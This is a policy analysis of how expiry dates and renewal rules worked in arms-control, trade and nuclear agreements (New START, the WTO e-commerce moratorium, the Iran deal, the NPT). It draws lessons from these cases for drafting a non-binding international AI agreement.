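New START, the last treaty in this series, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). The parties could extend it only once, for up to five years, and they did so in February 2021. Any further legal extension needed a new agreement.

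The limits had become hard to check long before they expired. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data about its forces, but said it would still keep to its limits. The United States then withheld its own data. For the treaty's last three years, each side relied largely on its own intelligence about the other's warheads.

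In September 2025 President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits for one more year. Geo.tv's *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that President Trump made no formal response, while Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports that he declined. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was grossly violating it. He wanted a better treaty that included China, which refused to join because it has far fewer warheads.

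The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Just before that, the Russian government said that neither side was bound any longer and that both were free to choose their next steps. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The two positions are compatible, because Russia could be legally free to exceed the limits and still choose to keep to them. But the United States did not match Lavrov's pledge with a statement like the one Vance made in 1977.

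*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes a reported "handshake deal" between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. Neither government published such a deal. If it existed, its six months ended in early August, when the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

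The governments have since argued mainly about who was responsible. According to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told a Russian state news agency that the United States had let the treaty end because it was ready to use its capacity to expand its deployed forces. Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms control agreement.

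It is hard to verify that both countries are still below 1,550 deployed warheads, because satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries. Experts cited by Geo.tv thought that each country could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years, so ten months is too short to show that restraint has lasted. A conditional promise is also fragile when neither side can check the condition. If American analysts wrongly conclude that Russia has exceeded the limit, the United States may respond, which would end Lavrov's pledge even though Russia had kept it.

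A promise to hold back "as long as others do" works best when outsiders can observe what the others are doing. That is a serious problem for limits on AI, because outsiders may be able to see a very large data centre under construction but not whether the computers inside are training a prohibited model or serving customers.

### The WTO moratorium on customs duties

The longest series of renewals in these cases was at the World Trade Organization. In May 1998 its members declared that they would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", such as downloaded software, music and films. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes the declaration and its successors as soft law. Members could hardly use the WTO's dispute system to challenge another member solely for breaking the moratorium, because ministers had not adopted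 it under any of the agreements that the system enforces.

The moratorium lasted from one ministerial conference to the next, normally about two years, and members could extend it only by consensus. They extended it eleven times in 27 years, according to *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026). Extensions were close to routine in the early years. The moratorium lapsed after the Seattle conference of 1999 and the Cancún conference of 2003 because the meetings failed on other subjects. Members restored it retroactively in 2001, and restored it again in 2004. When the pandemic later delayed a conference, a decision already made by the General Council, which runs the organization between conferences, prevented another gap.

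As trade in digital products grew, some developing countries came to see the moratorium as a loss of tariff revenue and of freedom to set policy. They also disagreed with richer members about its scope. Indonesia read it as covering only the transmission, not the value of the film or program sent. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block renewal, and members reached agreement only in the last days of the conference.

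The wording changed at the same time, as eTrade for all's *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* shows. In 2017 WTO members promised to maintain their practice until the next conference, due in 2019. In 2022 they added that, if the next conference was late, the moratorium would expire on 31 March 2024 unless ministers or the General Council extended it. In 2024 they agreed that it would last until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and that it "will expire on that date".

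The last sentence looks much stricter than it was. The earlier versions also ended at the next conference, and White & Case's *WTO Extends E-Commerce Tariff Moratorium as Broader Negotiations Continue* noted after the 2024 decision that a new consensus could extend the moratorium regardless of the old text. More importantly, some members were now willing to let the moratorium lapse, or at least to use that possibility in negotiations.

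Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors first asked for a permanent moratorium, while Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states each proposed extending it to the next conference. The United States then proposed an extension to the end of 2030, with a review after four years. India, a longtime critic of the moratorium, was willing to accept 2030 on certain conditions. Brazil and Türkiye insisted on a two-year extension, and the meeting ended without agreement.

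Barloon (2026), the US ambassador, says in *WTO General Council Meeting* that 164 members supported the compromise and two did not. Support of nearly 99% would have satisfied any majority rule, but the WTO required consensus. The result illustrates the leverage described in the section on renewal rules.

The dispute over length was also about when ministers would next negotiate the moratorium. An extension of about two years would have brought it back to them at the conference now due in 2028, and perhaps again in 2030. The American version would have removed the 2028 negotiation. Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14* reports that the talks also failed over unrelated matters, especially agriculture. A government that wants concessions on farm trade has a reason to prefer frequent renewals, even if it has no plan to tax downloads.

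Businesses wanted longer terms. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, an Indian technology industry association, told Ambey that companies had faced uncertainty even before the lapse, because they never knew what would happen at the next renewal. He thought six years would suit investment plans better than two. This is an argument against very short terms for the parts of an AI agreement that ask companies to build reporting systems or testing facilities.

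Members had also tied the moratorium to other decisions, including a promise not to bring intellectual property complaints about measures that broke no rule but harmed a member's expected benefits. That promise lapsed too, along with the WTO's work programme on electronic commerce. Linking renewals can help negotiators trade concessions, but if the package fails, participants lose commitments that might have survived separately.

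The United States kept its compromise offer open until the General Council met in early May. Türkiye then said it would not block a temporary extension, but the deadlock with Brazil continued, and the American offer ended with the meeting. The EU said members had been very close to an agreement in Yaoundé (EEAS, *EU Statement at the General Council meeting, 6-7 May 2026*, 2026). The General Council met again in October and took no decision on the lapsed moratorium (McLoone, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028 (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

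Some governments that wanted to continue made arrangements without the others. On 28 March 2026, a group of 67 members announced interim arrangements for an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which contains a ban on such duties that Jose expects to be permanent. A separate group led by the United States promised not to impose duties on one another's transmissions from 8 May. Farge's *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026) reported in April that 23 countries had signed up. Business Standard's *US and 18 WTO members reach consensus on not imposing ecom duties* (2026) gives a smaller number for the launch in May, but Jose also counts 23 that month.

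Both groups agreed that their promise covers the content as well as the transmission. Members who disliked the old moratorium for its unclear scope therefore saw other governments adopt the broader reading among themselves. The 67 were also replacing a temporary, unenforceable practice with treaty rules that have no planned end. They had begun negotiating those rules long before Yaoundé, but Jose says doubts about renewal made the clause on customs duties more important to them. Here the end date encouraged states to make the commitment binding, which drafters often hope such a date will prevent, but it had this effect only among states that wanted binding rules.

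These smaller agreements have problems too. Opponents have blocked the 67 members' attempt to add theirs to the WTO's rules. In July, India and Pakistan asked on what basis the agreement could use the WTO's staff and institutions, and Brazil and the United States also questioned its status, as reported in Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as depositary, the official who receives governments' ratifications. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the EU defended her right to do so. If some states may later want to continue an AI agreement without the others, the original text should specify whether they can keep its name, secretariat and records.

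In July 2026, a few months after the moratorium lapsed, Ambey saw few signs that governments were rushing to impose customs duties. But no member had imposed them during the moratorium either, and Jose thinks practical difficulties probably restrained governments more than the moratorium did. Customs officers, for example, cannot stop a download at a border. The case is therefore much better evidence of how governments bargain over renewal than of whether a voluntary promise restrains governments that want to act.

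### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran negotiated it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In November 2015, the US State Department told Congress that the deal was unsigned and consisted of political commitments. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and gave legal force to some related measures, including the removal of UN sanctions.

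The negotiators gave the limits different end dates so that Iran would return in stages to the same position as any other member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Measure | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms sales | October 2020 | Ended on time; a US attempt to extend them failed |
| UN restrictions on missile activities | October 2023 | Ended on time; European governments kept their own sanctions |
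| Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions | October 2025 | Three European governments used the power first |
| Limit on the number of centrifuges at the main enrichment plant | About 2026 | Iran stopped observing it by 2020 |
| Limits on enrichment level and uranium stockpile | About 2031 | Iran exceeded both in July 2019 |
| Extra monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium ore | About 2036 and 2041 | Iran stopped allowing it in 2021 |
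| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | None | Iran says that it still applies |

Opponents attacked these dates from the beginning, arguing that Iran could comply, wait and then build a large enrichment industry with international approval, after sanctions had ended and trade had made them hard to restore. President Obama gave this argument some support in April 2015 by saying that the relevant worry was years 13 to 15, when Iran might have advanced centrifuges and need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb.

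Supporters replied that Iran wouldn't have accepted permanent special limits, and that without any agreement it could expand its nuclear programme at once. The Obama administration estimated that Iran then needed two or three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that the deal would lengthen this to about a year for at least a decade. Supporters also argued that a later president would still have sanctions and military force available, along with better knowledge of Iran's programme from years of inspections. Some duties, including Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons, had no end date.

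Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal compared what it would allow in 2031 with permanent limits, while supporters compared it with what Iran could have done by then after fifteen years without limits. The right comparison depends on whether more pressure would have produced a better agreement. In January 2018 President Trump demanded that European governments help remove the end dates. They tried to negotiate a supplementary agreement with Washington but did not finish one. When he left the deal that May, he called its sunset provisions "totally unacceptable", though he also objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region.

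International inspectors had found Iran within the main nuclear limits when the United States restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the agreed 3.67% and fairly close to weapons grade. The central limits collapsed years before they were due to end, so nobody could observe what Iran would have done if they had expired on time.

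The October 2025 date nevertheless caused a crisis. Under Resolution 2231's "snapback" procedure, if a participant in the deal reported serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto in the Council usually prevents sanctions, but here any permanent member could veto the vote to keep them lifted, so a single government could restore sanctions and Russia and China could not stop it.

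On 18 October 2025, Britain, France and Germany would lose the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran. They started the procedure on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but judged that Iran had not done enough. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay won only four of the fifteen votes in the UN Security Council, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

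Governments disagreed about whether the end date had taken effect. Iran, Russia and China said on 18 October that resolution 2231 had expired and that the European governments had never been entitled to use snapback. The European governments replied that snapback had restored the older sanctions resolutions and cancelled the paragraph that would have ended them in October, so the end date no longer applied. Under either view, the deal's nuclear limits had no practical effect, and Iran was still bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

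Part of this trouble arose because the remedy was set to end before the limits. The right to restore UN sanctions ended in 2025, but the limits on enrichment were meant to last until about 2031. As the 2025 date approached, the European governments had to use their strongest tool or lose it, whatever the state of the negotiations. In a non-binding AI agreement, a similar remedy might be a right to suspend a participant's access to shared test results when it stops cooperating. That right should last at least as long as the promises it supports.

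### What a drafter can infer from these cases

| Limit | Term | Renewal rule | At the end date | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | One year from October 1958 | Each government for itself | United States extended once, then let its pledge expire | The three governments did not test for another twenty months |
| SALT I interim agreement | Five years from October 1972 | None | Two matching statements of restraint | Restraint lasted until 1986 |
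| New START | Ten years from February 2011 | One extension of up to five years | Conditional Russian pledge, no American one | Hard to verify |
| WTO moratorium | About two years at a time | Consensus | Routine renewal at first, then bargaining; blocked in 2026 | Few signs of new duties by July 2026 |
| Iran deal | Five to 25 years for most limits | None | Main limits had already collapsed | Dispute over whether resolution 2231 had ended |

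Governments did not clearly change their behaviour on the day any of these limits ended. They stopped observing the limits when their interests or relations changed, well before the end date in Iran's case and well after it for nuclear tests and SALT. Drafters who expect or fear that an expiry date will restart an activity are probably giving the date too much weight.

The dates had a stronger effect on negotiations. They determined when the United States and the Soviet Union had to declare their intentions in 1977, gave Brazil a chance to block a compromise in 2026, and led three European governments to restore sanctions in 2025. Before choosing a date, the drafter should therefore ask who would gain from a crisis then. An expiry date just after a major election, or just before a participant loses a right it values, makes a crisis more likely.

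Restraint lasted longest after 1977, when both governments had announced before the deadline what they would do after it. Participants in an AI agreement could similarly promise to state, three months before expiry, whether they will keep observing each limit if they cannot agree on renewal. This would not oblige anyone to continue, but it would let others plan for a lapse.

These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how often voluntary limits survive their end dates. In a less dramatic case, the US Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months in 1992. President Clinton extended the halt three times, and the final extension was to last until a comprehensive test ban treaty took effect. The treaty never did, yet the United States carried out no nuclear explosion for more than thirty years after September 1992. Although the halt was a national decision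 rather than an agreement between states, it began as a short-term measure with an end date, and including it would make end dates look much less disruptive.

Nuclear weapons also change more slowly than AI. A government that decides to exceed an expired missile limit may need years to build the missiles, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. A developer that has kept its chips and engineers could start a training run soon after a limit lapses. The long periods of restraint after the test moratorium and SALT I may be a poor guide to how long developers would keep observing an expired limit on AI training, especially if several companies had been waiting for it to expire.

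## Whether an end date prevents lock-in

An expiry date ends an agreement's text on a known day, but most of what makes an agreement hard to undo lies outside the text, in other laws, in payrolls and equipment, and in what negotiators have come to expect. An end date removes a few of these causes of lock-in, only makes governments decide again on others, and does nothing about the rest.

### Copies and citations

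In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report to the government on AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That September, California enacted a law on frontier AI developers that uses the same threshold. The threshold outlasted the order because state legislators put it in their own law, which an expiry date on the order would not have prevented.

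International texts spread in the same way. Governments adopted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade agreement, only provisionally and on an unclear legal basis, according to *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*. They applied it on those terms from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995, and the WTO's founding agreements incorporated its text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in words close to those the OECD adopted in November 2023. If the OECD principles had lapsed after five years, the definition would still be EU law, and changing it would take new EU legislation.

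Expiry therefore has no effect on copies. It does affect a law or contract that refers to an agreement's current list without reproducing it, perhaps in ways nobody intended. Suppose a national law requires safety tests for "the capabilities on the international list", and the list lapses because ministers could not agree on a meeting date. Developers could then argue that they no longer have to test. Participants can reduce both problems by drawing up, before each renewal, an inventory of the laws, standards and contracts that rely on the agreement, so that each government knows what else it has to change.

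### Offices and budgets

The UN General Assembly set up the Office of the High Commissioner for Refugees in 1951 with a three-year mandate. It extended the mandate five years at a time for half a century and removed the time limit in December 2003. Like the Pan American bureau of 1890, the office had an end date for decades, but no one seriously expected it to close.

An end date removes this cause of lock-in only if the office's funding and staff contracts also end on that date. If an AI agreement lapses but a national institute keeps its budget, the institute will look for other work or press for a new agreement.

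Domestic sunset laws are a direct test, because they put the end date on the agency itself. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and many other American states followed. Counting the agencies that legislatures closed would not show what these laws achieve, because some would have closed anyway.

A sunset deadline gives legislators an occasion to fix an agency that they mean to keep. Texas still runs one of the most active sunset programmes. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that, in its latest results, the state's sunset commission advanced 100 changes to statutes and 106 instructions to management, with estimated net savings of $135 million over five years.

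These results do not necessarily apply to other kinds of rule. Ryan Quandt's study of American states from 1963 to 2022, described in the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, separates sunset laws for agencies from those for regulations and those run by the executive, because earlier research had combined them. Temporary laws are also an unusual group. Fagan and Bilgel (2015) point out that legislators may add a sunset provision to a bill because it looks unlikely to pass without one.

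*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the renewal of a temporary law depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return if it expired. For example, sixteen provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which widened the American government's surveillance powers, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Most of Congress would not accept a return to the narrower powers that preceded the Act, so in March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the provisions permanent. It gave the other two new expiry dates, and they lapsed in 2020 when Congress could not agree on how to renew them.

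A drafter who wants an end date to help prevent lock-in should consider what rules would remain if the agreement lapsed. If every government has its own testing rules by then, participants can tolerate a lapse and bargain seriously over changes. Most will renew the agreement whatever its faults if they have no other rules to fall back on.

The best evidence for end dates comes from *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, a study of why policies last once they pass, based mainly on referendums in American states. Its data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about the issue after the vote. The study found no evidence that policies last because they win people over. If international commitments also persist because nobody looks at them, an expiry date addresses the cause by making the parties decide whether to renew.

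### What companies build

An end date can affect what companies build while the agreement is still in force, because companies plan ahead. Suppose a developer can meet a reporting commitment either by building a permanent system for $10 million or by paying contractors $3 million a year (the figures are invented). If the commitment lasts two years, the contractors cost $6 million, so the developer hires them and builds nothing it will later want to protect. If it lasts five years, the contractors would cost $15 million, so the developer builds the system.

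This works only if the company expects the commitment to end on schedule. If it expects a 60% chance of renewal every two years, the commitment will last five years on average (2 divided by 0.4), and building is cheaper again. In this example, any renewal chance above 40% makes building cheaper. If everyone expects governments to renew a commitment, companies have almost the same incentives as they would with no end date.

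Once a company has paid for a system to meet a commitment, it may prefer the commitment to continue, especially if new competitors would have to pay as well. It may also keep complying after the end date out of convenience. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) shows that a temporary law can keep influencing organizations' behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A non-binding agreement has no legal enforcement to lose, so all of its influence on companies could continue after the end date.

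Short terms can also discourage useful investment, a complaint businesses made about the WTO moratorium. A company that relies on contractors for two years may never develop the expertise to notice a dangerous result.

### The expired text as a starting point

When governments meet to replace an agreement, they usually begin with the old one. How much this matters depends on how states make decisions, and Galbraith (2015) compares four theories in *Temporary International Legal Regimes as Frames for Permanent Ones*.

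Rational design, the approach behind Koremenos's work on treaty terms, holds that governments choose rules that serve their interests. On this view, a temporary regime influences its successor mainly because governments learn from it. If a reporting threshold turned out to be useless, they would drop it.

The other three theories attribute more influence to the temporary regime. In historical institutionalism, early choices create costs and interests that narrow later choices. For example, agencies that have trained their staff on one threshold find it expensive to switch to another. In constructivism, states form their ideas of what is normal by dealing with one another, so after some years of shared reporting, a government that refuses to report looks like an offender. In behavioural international law, which draws on psychology, negotiators who have worked with one number for years may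 treat it as the natural starting point, even if nobody remembers why an earlier delegation chose it.

Galbraith applied the theories to refugee law, international criminal law and environmental law. Her cases did not all support one theory, but together they showed that temporary regimes can have "outsized influence" on permanent ones.

Refugee law is a clear example of this continuity. In the 1920s, governments working through the League of Nations made arrangements for particular groups, such as Russians and Armenians, and some of these were only recommendations. The 1951 Refugee Convention still covers people whom governments had recognized as refugees under the arrangements of 1926 and 1928. The convention originally covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, but a 1967 protocol removed that limit.

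In international criminal law, governments kept some features of temporary courts when they created a permanent one, but not others. The UN Security Council created temporary tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and for Rwanda in 1994. Ambrus and Wessel, in *Between Pragmatism and Predictability*, write that such courts received poorly thought-out procedures, which mix party-led and judge-led trials, because states set them up case by case. The permanent International Criminal Court, whose statute governments adopted in 1998, also mixes the two. But the temporary tribunals could take cases away from national courts, a power that states would not accept over their own courts. The permanent court may act only when a country is unwilling or unable to prosecute.

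Climate agreements have changed the most. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for richer countries, initially for 2008 to 2012. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, although governments later let some Kyoto carbon credits count towards those targets.

A study of how temporary regimes shape permanent ones can only use fields in which a permanent regime followed, so it cannot show how often temporary regimes leave nothing behind. In the criminal and climate examples, negotiators kept procedures and technical machinery but changed the parts that would have burdened powerful states the most. This suggests that an AI agreement's definitions or reporting forms are more likely to outlast it than a ban on some kind of training.

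An end date forces governments to make a fresh decision, but they make it with the old text in front of them. *Treaty Stasis* (2014) makes a similar point about applying old treaties to new technologies, which is that the treaty prescribes no single answer but "frames the edges of the puzzle". The wording of the renewal question may also matter. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, argues that how a treaty presents options to states strongly affects which ones they choose. If the only question on the agenda is whether to extend, participants will discuss small changes to the existing text. A clause can require the secretariat or a group of outside experts to present at least one different draft six months before the end date.

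### Rules that harden without changing

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz (2025) offers an explanation of why weak early rules on technology are so hard to improve. When a technology is new, a few states control most of it and nobody understands its effects well, so governments want different things and can agree only on declarations and guidelines. As the technology spreads and people learn more about it, states become able to agree on binding law. By then, however, industries and public agencies have grown up around the technology and its first rules, so the law mostly repeats the old guidelines.

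Nuclear power is Rabitz's example of a mature technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding rules on the physical protection of nuclear material in the 1970s, and a convention gave them legal force in 1980. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted two conventions within a year, one on notifying others of an accident and one on assistance. These also turned existing non-binding rules and practices into law, but did nothing to prevent accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its technical provisions had previously been voluntary, and its rules on reporting and review are weak. Problems with notification that appeared in 1986 remained after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

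We would expect that record if lock-in were at work, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Governments with reactors may never have wanted foreign inspectors to judge their safety, in 1978 or in 1994. Rabitz's argument depends on the counterfactual claim that states would have created stronger oversight if industries and institutions had not already grown up around nuclear power. He cites several scholars who think stronger oversight was needed, but that does not show that governments would have agreed to it.

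Rabitz's example of a technology at an early stage is synthetic biology, the design and re-engineering of living things. The World Health Organization has issued non-binding guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes. Decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity mostly repeat existing commitments. Research is concentrated in China and a handful of industrialized countries, and the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies. Rabitz sees no lock-in yet but expects today's weak rules to contribute to it later, so this half of the theory is still a prediction.

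He places AI at the same early stage, with deep uncertainty about its risks and research concentrated in a few countries. An end date would remove only one element of the lock-in he describes. If the IAEA's 1978 safety standards had expired after ten years, the reactors, the companies and the agency would have remained, and governments would probably have adopted similar standards again.

The theory suggests a better use for the end date, which is to schedule revision. The best time to rewrite an early rule is after states have learned enough to agree and before too much depends on the rule. Drafters cannot calculate that moment in advance, but an agreement that comes up for renewal every two years is more likely to be open for revision at that point than one with a ten-year term. This reasoning assumes that the ability to build frontier systems will spread, as reactor technology did. If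 it stays with a few companies, governments may disagree as much at the third renewal as at the start.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty becomes permanent

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although binding, shows how an end date can lead to the permanence it was meant to prevent. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty would "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for one or more further fixed periods. The article did not offer the option of ending the treaty immediately.

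Before the conference met in New York in April 1995, observers thought two outcomes most likely, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Either a majority would vote to make the treaty permanent, or all parties would agree on rolling 25-year extensions. Many states without nuclear weapons feared that permanence would let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. They had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty, which also committed those powers to pursue disarmament, and the extension decision was their best chance to press for it.

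Opponents of permanent extension were outnumbered. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three proposals. Canada's, for permanent extension, had 111 sponsors, well over half of the 175 delegations present. Indonesia's had 14, and Mexico submitted the third alone. Sponsors of permanence could have forced a vote, but a treaty extended against strong opposition would have lost authority, so the two sides bargained.

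According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the treaty's permanence to a stronger review process and a list of principles and objectives. A Canadian ambassador called the goal "permanence with accountability". The parties agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings before each one. They also set out a disarmament programme that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and adopted a resolution on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

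On 11 May 1995, the president of the NPT Review and Extension Conference declared that a majority supported extending the treaty indefinitely and that no vote was necessary. The final text, *Extension of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), records that majority but does not claim that everyone agreed. Malaysia's delegate immediately said that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have ended differently. He had wanted rolling 25-year periods, which would in practice have kept the treaty in force while giving its members a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers' performance. Jordan still preferred that solution too but accepted the majority's wishes. Syria objected because Israel had not joined the treaty.

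The NPT has lasted better than the promises that came with it. The test ban has still not taken effect, and in May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without an agreed outcome. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed from the draft a statement that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The UN's disarmament chief reminded the parties that their legal obligations remained. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) finds that follow-through on the treaty is weak despite strong stated support.

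In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in exchange for commitments that depended on later goodwill. Supporters of permanence can answer that the treaty might otherwise be in danger now, because another 25-year term would have run out around 2020, and a renewal conference would have faced both a pandemic and much worse relations between the nuclear powers. The end date gave the weaker parties real influence, but they could use it only once. Giving it up made the treaty safer from the kind of deadlock that has since stopped three review conferences.

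To keep participants from making the agreement permanent at renewal, drafters can write the clause to allow only further fixed terms, each no longer than the first. Because the agreement is non-binding, governments could still announce a permanent commitment, but they would need to adopt a new text, and those that disagreed could stay with the old one.

### The case against an end date

The most obvious danger of an end date is that a safeguard will lapse when people need it most. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004, although many legislators still supported it, because opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewal. An AI agreement made after a serious accident might come up for renewal once memory of the accident has faded, or during a crisis between its main participants.

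The danger of a lapse depends on what the safeguard does. If governments test models because they want the results, they can continue after a lapse without anyone's consent. A limit that each side keeps only because the other does is more fragile. A drafter can leave incident alerts without an end date and let the limits extend automatically once, for six months, if the participants are still negotiating. A second extension should require an explicit decision, or automatic extension will become the norm.

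Another objection is that a known end date attracts lobbying. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argues that American laws with sunset provisions lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the political process. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent only in 2015. Companies that used the credit had to ask for each extension.

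Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that Kysar's case is persuasive for taxes but that she applies it too broadly. Lobbying at renewal can also be useful. *Law and the Limits of Government*, which includes the chapter *Short-to medium-term residual effects*, says one reason legislatures pass temporary laws is the information that lobbies reveal. AI developers know more than governments about what a threshold costs and which systems it misses, and a renewal gives them a reason to share that knowledge. Governments then need their own experts to check what developers tell them.

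Preparation for a rush is a more serious problem than lobbying. Suppose, with invented figures, that two governments each gain 3 a year if both hold back their developers and 1 a year if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 that year, and both race every year afterwards. If the agreement cannot be renewed, each government does better by racing in the final year. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

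A chance of renewal makes restraint more attractive, because a government that races gives up the possible next term. If each term lasts *n* years and renewal always has the same probability, restraint is worthwhile in the final year as long as that probability is at least 1/(*n* + 1), which is one half for a one-year term, a third for two years and a sixth for five. But a year's lead in AI may be worth much more than in this example. If racing alone brought 13 instead of 5, a two-year agreement would need a renewal chance of about 71%, more than the 60% in the earlier model of ten mostly willing governments deciding by consensus. A short term combined with a demanding renewal rule therefore makes a rush more likely. The calculation also assumes that each side notices when the other starts to race, and restraint is harder to sustain at any point in the term if they don't.

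The last objection is that some bargains must be made while the future is uncertain and must then last. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements made before a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI progress. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of future resources and the loser 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so the gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1). An agreement to take 5,000 units each would give both governments fifty times that amount.

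The offer becomes less attractive to whoever pulls ahead. On the same assumptions, a government with a 95% chance of winning would accept no less than about 6,300 units, which leaves at most about 3,700 for the other. At 99%, its minimum would be about 9,100. If the agreement expired at that point, the new terms would reflect the new balance of power, and the insurance that both governments wanted at the start would be gone. Forethought adds that the governments might race before the expiry date to strengthen their bargaining positions.

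This seems to contradict Koremenos, for whom uncertainty about who will gain is a reason to choose a fixed term. But in her model the parties still need each other at renewal, so the early loser can insist on better terms, whereas in Forethought's example the winner no longer needs the loser. Cooperation on incident reports or safety tests is closer to Koremenos's model, because one country's accident can harm the other regardless of which is ahead. An agreement to divide future power or resources is closer to Forethought's example, and a short term would defeat its purpose.

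A non-binding agreement is poorly suited to that second kind of bargain, with or without an end date, because a government that has gained a decisive advantage can ignore a declaration as easily the day after signing it as the day after it expires. Forethought recognizes that even a formal agreement would be hard to enforce, and discusses mutual monitoring and AI systems built to carry out the terms. It also sees a use for limited durations, since leaders may agree to things before the AI boom that they would later recognize as unwise.

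One precedent is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which had no end date but allowed for a review after thirty years in force, partly because nobody knew what Antarctic resources were worth. No party asked for a review when it became possible in 1991, and the parties agreed to ban mining that same year. A review clause can therefore reassure governments that are unsure about a long commitment without giving the stronger side a date on which to demand new terms.

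### Matching the clause to the cause

| Cause of lock-in | What expiry does | Clause feature that helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later treaties copy the text | Nothing | A date printed beside every threshold and definition, so that copies show their age | Each copy needs its own amendment |
| National laws, standards and contracts cite it | Nothing for copied wording; may cut off a rule that refers to the current list | Inventory of these rules before each renewal | Parliaments and companies decide whether to change them |
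| Offices and budgets | Removes the cause if funding and contracts end too; otherwise forces a decision | Same end date for the mandate, the money and the staff contracts | Staff and users will argue for renewal |
| Companies invest around it | Discourages investment beforehand if companies believe the date; does nothing about money already spent | Short terms for technical limits, longer ones for useful reporting systems | Companies that have paid may want the rule to continue |
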